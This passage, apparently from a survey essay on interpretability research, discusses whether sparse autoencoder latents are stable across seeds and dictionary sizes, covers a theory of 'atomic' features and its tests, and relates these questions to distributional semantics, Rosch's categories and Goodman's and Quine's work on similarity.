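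Their remedy splits the latents' values for each patch *i* into a smooth part *s_i*, which it should share with its neighbours, and a local part *r_i* for edges and small objects. For each pair of neighbouring patches, training adds a cost proportional to

$$\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2$$

so the smooth parts should agree and the local parts should differ. A further term stops the local parts from growing without limit.

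On synthetic data with known concepts, this change improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. The researchers built that data from smooth and local parts like those the method assumes, so the test favours the new method. The results on DINOv2 are more persuasive. For all four types of autoencoder tested, the latents matched labelled concepts better and covered whole regions more often, but reconstruction became worse, mostly in the fine detail. A comparison based only on sparsity and reconstruction would therefore have favoured the fragmented latents, as it favoured the wrong dictionary in *Sparse but Wrong*.

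## Whether sparse codes settle on the same units, 2025 to 2026

If rare activity marks out the concepts in a network's activations, two researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the same network should get mostly the same latents. Many of the latents should still match if one researcher uses a larger dictionary or different text. Agreement wouldn't prove that the shared latents mean anything. Principal component analysis returns the same directions whenever it is run on the same data, and that doesn't show that the directions stand for concepts. But disagreement would count against the claim, because two very different dictionaries can't both be the list of the network's concepts.

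### Thirty per cent in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose looked for the one-to-one pairing between the two autoencoders with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

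Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these "orphan" latents were easy to interpret even though they depended on the seed. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest partner under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that appeared under more seeds did have higher scores on average.

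Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Overlap fell when the researchers allowed more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. Dorrell shows that for an idealised L1 dictionary with at least *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents for *N* data points, every local optimum is also a global one. For 1,000 data points, that is about 500,000 latents, enough for the dictionary to memorise the data, so agreement at that width would mean little.

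Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency between runs, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This figure is an average similarity over matched pairs, so it isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's share of latents above a threshold. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.69 is included in the average but falls below the threshold.

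### Which latents come back

Researchers can estimate how often each latent recurs by training many autoencoders with different random seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of these unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

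The unstable latents were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their explanations were also more likely to mention fragments of words. This counts against the idea that the rarest directions are the most meaningful.

An unstable latent may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, and nearly every run found them. The latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although different runs learned similar subspaces for them, with different axes. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also span similar subspaces from run to run, so the same thing may be happening there, but the researchers don't claim that it explains every case.

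Frequency isn't a very good predictor of stability, though. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a single run on Pythia-70m to predict which latents would return under two other seeds. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a stable latent ranks above an unstable one (0.5 for guessing). Activation frequency scored 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was how closely a latent's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, whereas the researchers had expected isolated ones to be, because every run would be forced to find them.

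In the same experiments, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The drop at 256 isn't surprising, because Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions and there are far too many ways to write a vector in that space as a sum of 256 directions out of 8,192.

### Taking Einstein apart

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested GPT-2 small autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for completeness and atomicity.

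To test whether a dictionary was complete, they "stitched" latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now adding it twice, so they could replace the old latents it resembled with the new one. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's error rose sharply on text containing that phrase.

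To test whether the latents could be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small ordinary dictionary, which suggests that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in small ones.

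I find the second test less convincing than the first. The components found for Einstein, which were science, fame, Germany and astronomy, also describe Johannes Kepler. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and whatever is particular to Einstein could be in the other 45%. A network might also give related concepts similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for months and seasons, without building one out of the others. The meta-SAE split Android, the operating system, into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities looks more like an association than a component.

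### The atomic theory

The strongest recent case for the claim accepts most of these findings and explains them differently. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a postulate about a model's representation *f*(*x*) of a text *x*:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The atoms are the *M* directions *a_i*, each of length 1. The strengths *z_i*(*x*) are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero for any one text *x*. The directions may overlap, but no combination of up to 2*K* of them may come close to cancelling out, so two different descriptions with at most *K* atoms each can't give the same vector.

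Their first theorem shows that no other dictionary that meets the same conditions and describes every text exactly can have shorter descriptions than the atoms do. If such a dictionary has fewer entries than there are atoms, it must use at least 2*K* of its entries for some text. If it has the same size and the same maximum description length as the atoms, it has the same entries, possibly in a different order. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries with descriptions of the same length.

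The proof assumes that the texts are "rich". Every set of *K* atoms must occur together in some text without any others, and their strengths must vary enough that no finite list of fixed relationships between them covers all the cases. Lewis Smith's coloured shapes don't meet this condition because no shape has two colours, so the theorem doesn't rule out his sparser dictionary of nine combinations. Hierarchies don't meet it either, because no text activates "poodle" without "dog". Nostalgebraist's mixture of animals, Latin and Rust code shows how hard the condition is for ordinary language to meet.

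A second theorem, the recovery principle, drops the richness condition and applies to dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. It requires each atom to appear without any given other atom at least some fixed share of the time, and it assumes the dictionary has the right *K*. If *p_i* is the share of texts that contain atom *i*, and the atoms are numbered from the most common to the least, a well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* whenever

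$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that wouldn't fit even in a perfect dictionary of that size, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. So larger dictionaries should recover more of the most common atoms. In this theory each text must contain few atoms, but rarer atoms are harder to find.

The guarantee is weak. If the atoms' frequencies are inversely proportional to the square of their rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. In the researchers' simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

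### Why not "sidewalktree"?

Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with someone who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This takes two vocabulary words, the same number as "tree" and "sidewalk", but makes the description of the lone tree longer.

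The example works only if longer descriptions of unusual scenes matter enough. Suppose the tree and sidewalk appear together on 90% of days and the tree appears alone on the other 10%. The invented vocabulary then needs an average of 1.1 words a day, and the ordinary one needs 1.9. As in the thunder-and-lightning result, an autoencoder with a penalty on average activity would lower that penalty by learning "sidewalktree". The theorem avoids this because it limits the number of atoms in any one description and doesn't reward using fewer. It can also be consistent with Dorrell's result that widening a dictionary divides the data ever more finely, because Dorrell penalizes all activity, however little there is, and allows dictionaries far larger than the number of atoms.

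### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. At 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron ones had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. The shares were lower at 512 latents (59% and 51%) and at 32,768 (48% and 39%), even though the 32,768-latent dictionary had only two larger ones to match.

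It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share latents. Across five collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%, and usually almost none. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared datasets. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because when two of them have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them by a large angle.

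The most surprising prediction is that, as a dictionary grows, a latent for a broad concept should break up into narrower ones and later return alongside them. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, and other latents were active on the rest. At 131,072, a latent for "a" was again active on at least 93% of each group, and "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" also had their own latents.

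The researchers had also raised the number of active latents, *K*, from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the small dictionaries 128 as well, the broad latent no longer disappeared. Its break-up may have come mostly from allowing too few active latents, the problem that *Sparse but Wrong* describes. This fits the theory, which requires the right *K*, but it weakens the evidence that the broad latent returned because the dictionaries were larger.

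Peng and colleagues regard mixed latents as "molecules" that should split into atoms when more latents are available. On this view, Leask and colleagues found molecules. The "a" latents partly support this view, because the typical similarity between their directions fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072.

### Can both sets of results be right?

Peng and colleagues also varied the seed for the Gemini model. The share of matching directions fell with size, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but the number of matches rose:

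| Latents | Matches under another seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow. Under the recovery principle, a larger dictionary contains a longer list of common atoms that every run finds, plus an even larger remainder that depends on the seed. Both descriptions fit the table. The middle column is reassuring for a researcher who wants some reliable units rather than a complete list.

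If this is right, common latents should be the stable ones. In Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, a latent's frequency predicted whether it persisted with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. Lim and colleagues found a much lower AUROC, 0.61, when they used frequency to predict stability across seeds. Part of the difference may come from how the two papers defined frequency. Peng and colleagues counted only activations stronger than the dictionary's median, so their measure combines frequency with strength. Lim and colleagues counted every activation, and in their data average strength predicted stability much better than frequency did, with an AUROC of 0.78.

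Other differences between the studies are harder to settle. Paulo and Belrose required encoders to match as well as decoders, and studied activations for single tokens inside a network. Peng and colleagues studied finished embeddings of whole texts. They call activations inside language models a natural next test.

### From unique to meaningful

If the atomic theory is correct for some model and a large enough autoencoder finds its atoms, the theorems imply that the dictionary is the right one. But the theorems assume that sparse atoms exist and can't establish it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate. The postulate fails in a simple case, the 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues created in a plane, because any three directions in a plane can cancel out. Those features were real, since the researchers had put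 them there, but no theorem of this kind covers them.

Atoms needn't correspond to separate things in the world either. Peng and colleagues point out that no dictionary can separate two things that always occur together in the training texts. The postulate also doesn't distinguish concepts from other sparse ingredients, such as Olshausen and Field's randomly lit pixels.

Agreement between different models would be better evidence that atoms reflect the world, since two models are less likely to share accidents of training. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had about 11,000 latents whose activity matched closely, including ones for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, but these made up only about 8% of each dictionary.

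Agreement does help rule out some misleading successes. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the latents' explanations could still get high detection scores. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which detection scores alone might not have done.

Peng and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why atoms might also be nameable. If people and language models both describe the world sparsely, both may be under pressure to use the same concepts. They point to Swadesh lists, which linguists compile from concepts that have a word in almost every language, such as "knee", "river" and "to drink". But people everywhere have knees and need to drink, so common experience could explain the shared words without any principle about efficient vocabularies.

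The theory also doesn't cover what a network does with its atoms. Embeddings are a poor place to find out because they are the model's final output, so no later layer uses them. The best evidence that a network relies more on the latents that dictionaries agree on comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed latents from their GPT-2 dictionaries and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable latents worsened prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. But they removed latents in random groups, so the result doesn't show that any one stable latent is a unit the model computes with.

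## Whether statistics and meaning are rivals at all, from 1954 to the present

Researchers who test sparse autoencoders usually compare the directions that a statistic selects with the concepts that people recognise. This test is fair only if the researchers can identify the concepts without relying on the statistics of text. A tradition in linguistics dating back to the 1950s suggests this may be hard, because a word's meaning depends largely on which other words appear around it.

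### The company a word keeps

In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of a word, or any other element of a language, as the sum of its environments. An environment is the set of other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its own position. He argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their distributions tend to differ. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into nearly all the same sentences, except those about the names themselves, but "lawyer" doesn't fit into many sentences about eye examinations. Harris suggested measuring this by asking people which words they would substitute for "oculist", without asking them what anything means. Language models learn from a similar task, predicting a word from its surroundings.

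The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957). His example was that sentences about milking cows show part of the meaning of "cows", and people don't say such sentences about lionesses. *Back to Bacon* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls Firth's line the implicit slogan of language-model research.

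Neither Harris nor Firth thought that the company a word keeps was all there is to its meaning. Harris wrote that form and meaning have similar but not identical structures, since a person can have an idea or a feeling that is hard to express in the available language. Firth treated company as one level of meaning among several, along with grammar, sound and the situation in which people speak. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the "oculist" example to Harris, thought that nobody could establish even that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue in *What company do words keep?* that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks routinely cite together, held distinct theories.

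Harris treats the agreement between the statistics of text and the meanings of words as a correlation, which could turn out to be weak. Sahlgren (2008) goes further, arguing that, under the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. If so, statistics and meaning agree by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

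### Company is not rarity

These theories use a different statistic from sparse methods. Stubbs (2013) distinguishes two things one can observe in a collection of texts, how frequent an item is and how it is distributed. "Oculist" is presumably much rarer than "eye doctor", though they mean nearly the same thing, and many unrelated words must be about as rare as "oculist".

Firth called the relation between words that keep company "mutual expectancy", because each leads people to expect the other. In a passage that Stubbs quotes, he says that one of the meanings of "night" is that it goes with "dark". Strong expectancy is awkward for a sparse method, because the L1 penalty is most likely to merge the pairs that interested Firth most. The comparison isn't exact, because Firth was describing words in different positions, while an autoencoder works on one activation at a time. But the activation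 at "milk" may well carry information about the cows mentioned a few words earlier.

The distributional view does help to explain why a language model's activations contain meaning at all. A model that predicts words from their company has to keep track of that company. The view doesn't explain why some axes in the activations would be better than others. Researchers usually compare distributional vectors by their dot product or by the angle between them, and neither changes if they rotate the whole space. For any rotation *Q*,

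$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x \cdot y$$

The rotation keeps "oculist" and "eye doctor" the same distance apart, even if it turns every sparse axis into a dense one. Someone could therefore believe that meaning is nothing but distribution without having an opinion on whether "cat" is a better axis than "cat plus car".

Harris had a statistical method for dividing an utterance into morphemes (the smallest units of grammar, such as "big" and "ness"), and it didn't use rarity. A linguist counts how many different sounds can follow the utterance's first sound, its first two sounds, and so on. A peak in the count suggests a boundary. For example, the count is low after "quickl", which is almost always followed by "y", and high after "quickly", which almost anything can follow.

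Harris's units didn't always have clear meanings. He divided "persist" in two because English also has "consist", "resist" and "pertain", but left "person" whole because English has no similar set of words for it. Few speakers could explain what "per" contributes to "persist". In Cherokee verbs, Harris identified one prefix by its distribution and then translated it as roughly "another person, you as first choice", adding that this meaning might not exist for the speakers. Researchers who label latents also tend to find the unit first and then look for a description.

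### Wings and feathers

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch connected statistics to categories of things rather than words. Rosch and colleagues (1976) pointed out that creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur are. Tversky and Hemenway (1984) give a longer list for birds, in which beaks tend to go with wings, flying, eating worms and building nests. Good categories follow these clusters, and if every combination of attributes were equally likely, people would have no reason to divide the world in one way rather than another.

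*Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch's summary of this work, opens with an encyclopedia imagined by Jorge Luis Borges, which has a category for animals that have just broken a flower vase. Such animals are extremely rare, but Rosch notes that no culture classifies animals this way. Someone who knows that an animal belongs to the category can infer little else about it.

Rosch's group also tested which level of category fits the clusters best. They asked people to list the attributes of things at three levels, such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. People listed very few attributes for furniture, many more for chairs, and not significantly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs. Rosch called the middle level basic because it is the most general level whose members share many attributes. For living things, the basic level was one level higher than expected, at "tree" rather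 than "oak".

The two sides of the argument about Lucius Bushnaq's animal-drawing network seem compatible, because attributes can be dense within a category even if categories rarely overlap. Nearly every bird has wings, feathers and a beak, for example, though nothing is both a bird and a chair. Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of competing categories. A sparse method should be able to find such categories. If wings, feathers and a beak have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together, representing them with three separate latents gives an L1 norm of 3, while a single "bird" latent gives √3, or about 1.73.

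The fit is only partial. "Bird" is a good category because wings come with feathers, and that would still be true in a place where half the animals were birds. No object is both a bird and a chair, but one sentence can mention both. Categories at different levels are also nested, since every collie is a dog and every dog is a mammal, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in this situation. Rosch studied concrete objects, so her results are weak evidence about concepts such as legal obligation or a model's uncertainty.

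Rosch's measure of a good category has a problem too. The cue validity of an attribute is the probability that something belongs to the category, given that it has the attribute. Rosch proposed that the total over a category's attributes is highest at the basic level. But every bird is an animal, so

$$P(\text{animal} \mid \text{wings}) \ge P(\text{bird} \mid \text{wings})$$

and the same holds for any other attribute. Over a fixed list of attributes, the broader category can never do worse. "Animal" can have a lower total than "bird" only because people list fewer attributes for it. Rarity has the opposite bias, since "one-legged bird" is always at least as rare as "bird". Neither statistic finds the middle level without help from people, who decide what to put on the list.

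Rosch originally thought of attributes as inherent in the real world, but she noticed that some of the attributes people listed made sense only to someone who already had the categories. People recognize a chair's "seat" as a seat only if they know what a chair is, and a piano is large for furniture but small for a building. People may also define attributes in ways that make their existing categories look more distinct. Rosch concluded that analysts therefore had no clear place to start.

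### Green, grue and the choice of similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already shown in the 1950s how much depends on the choice of attributes. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date are blue.

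The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would need a date to define "green". Sums and differences of concepts are symmetrical in the same way. To someone who starts with "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", "cat" is the mixture. Sparsity can often break the tie between those axes, but not between green and grue, which have applied to exactly the same things so far and are therefore equally rare.

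Goodman later argued more generally, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), that counting shared properties can't measure how similar two things are. If belonging to any group of things counts as a property, then in a world of *n* things every pair shares exactly 2^(*n*−2) properties, so a cat has as many in common with a car as with a dog.

Rarity doesn't help here either. Suppose only properties that belong to exactly *k* things count. Every pair then shares

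$$\binom{n-2}{k-2}$$

of them, which is again the same for all pairs. In a world of ten things, any two share eight of the properties that belong to exactly three things, whether or not they have anything interesting in common.

So people have to decide which properties are important, and Goodman pointed out that their importance varies with the circumstances. Two glasses of clear liquid look more like each other than like a glass of red liquid. But if one clear liquid is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person should group the red liquid with the clear water.

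An autoencoder avoids Goodman's tie because it doesn't treat all groups of tokens alike. It can use only directions in the activation space, and its training measures errors by distance in that space. But the distance is itself a choice of similarity, and it can change the answer. For two equally common concepts, let *q*/*p* again be the share of one's inputs that also contain the other. If their directions meet at an angle φ, the L1 penalty is lower on the sum and difference axes when

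$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{\cos(\varphi/2) + \sin(\varphi/2) - 1}{\sin(\varphi/2)}$$

At 90 degrees this gives the earlier threshold of 0.586, and at 60 degrees it gives 0.732. If *q*/*p* is 0.65, the sum and difference have the lower penalty at 90 degrees, but the separate concepts have it at 60. In a simple network without normalisation, a researcher could change the angle by skewing the space, then adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The network would give the same outputs, but the sparsest description of its activations would use different units.

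W. V. Quine, a colleague of Goodman's, gave a more hopeful account of where standards of similarity come from. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine writes that humans are born with a sense of similarity, presumably because natural selection favoured creatures whose groupings helped them predict what would happen. Science then gradually replaces this sense with standards based on its own theories. On this view, some groupings lead to better predictions than others, even though data alone don't determine which groupings count.

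Quine also discussed the puzzle of the ravens. A black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", yet a green leaf, which is an instance of the second claim, doesn't seem to be evidence about ravens. Quine proposed that a predicate can be suitable for generalising even if its negation is not. Rarity gives the right answer here, since ravens are rarer than non-ravens, but the wrong one in a mostly French corpus, where French is more common than non-French.

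*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, suggests that AI research should evade this problem instead of solving it. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders do something like this when they adopt ordinary distance and a sparsity penalty, then check whether the results are useful.

### A judge that learned from the same text

Auto-interpretability scores rely on one language model to judge the latents of another. Both models learned from large collections of human writing, which often share much of their material. The statistics of that writing shaped both the activations and the concepts the judge uses to describe them. Both models are likely to learn a pattern that is prominent in text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the pattern matches anything outside text.

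This affects which patterns the judge can describe. If a network represented a real property for which English has no short description, the judge would probably give its latent a low score, however pure the latent was. The scores still aren't circular, because an explanation can fail to predict where a latent is active, as Chen found with explanations taken from other latents.

Goodman saw a similar difficulty in psychology. He argued that when laboratory experiments produce a scale of similarity between, say, colours, they create a measure of similarity rather than reflect an existing one. A standard scoring pipeline may likewise become the definition of interpretability for the people who use it. This problem is separate from the flaws that audits have found in particular tests.

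Rosch tried to find evidence that didn't depend on people's descriptions. Her group drew the outlines of objects, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and measured how much they overlapped. Two cars overlapped far more than a car and a motorcycle did, while two sports cars overlapped only a little more than two cars. These overlaps pointed to the same basic level as the lists of attributes had. The nearest equivalents for autoencoders are properties that researchers can check without a language model, such as whether a character is Arabic or where the pieces are on a chessboard.

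The success of sparsity may also reveal more about what people call an interpretable feature than about networks. People tend to think of such a feature as a yes-or-no question whose answer is usually no. Sparse latents fit this description, but principal components don't, because they vary on almost every input. Detection tests are based on whether a passage activates the latent, which is an odd question to ask about a quantity like temperature. Comparing scores latent by latent also favours sparse dictionaries, because each latent accounts for only a tiny part of what the network does, and a small part is easier to describe.

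Still, the result could have been different, since most rare patterns in a text have no short description. The fact that many latents have good descriptions is therefore evidence about text and networks as well as about people's idea of a feature.

### Three questions instead of one

The original question becomes clearer when it is asked separately about names, real factors and use.

For names, the question is whether rarely active directions have short descriptions more often than other directions. The distributional view doesn't settle this by definition, because it concerns the company words keep, not rarity. The question is factual, but the answer depends on the vocabulary and the judge. A cardiologist could name directions in a medical model that mean nothing to most people, and the answer could change if the judge learned new concepts.

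When researchers know the real factors behind the data, as with synthetic data or board games, whether sparse directions match those factors is a factual question. For ordinary text, someone first has to decide what counts as a factor, for example whether to count thunder and lightning or the storm behind them. Quine's approach would be to prefer whichever grouping better predicts new cases, such as texts from a different source. Researchers can then test sparse directions against that standard, but they have to choose it themselves, because the statistics of the original text don't determine it.

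Whether a network uses a direction depends least on anyone's vocabulary. Harris drew a similar distinction for languages when he asked whether a distributional structure exists in the language and whether it also exists in the speakers. He said it exists in the language, because the relations hold in the data, but that its existence in the speakers is a question of fact that analysing distributions doesn't fully investigate. Coining the word "analyticity", for example, shows that a speaker can combine "-ic" and "-ity" now, but doesn't show that the habit existed before. Steering a network has the same limitation, since a network may respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use.

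But the effect of adding a direction to the activations doesn't depend on how similarity is measured. In the skewed network, adding the corresponding direction for "cat" changes the output exactly as adding the original direction did before the skew, even though the sparsest dictionary may have changed. Whether sparse training finds the directions a network uses is therefore a factual question, and the answer could be no even if every latent had a good name.
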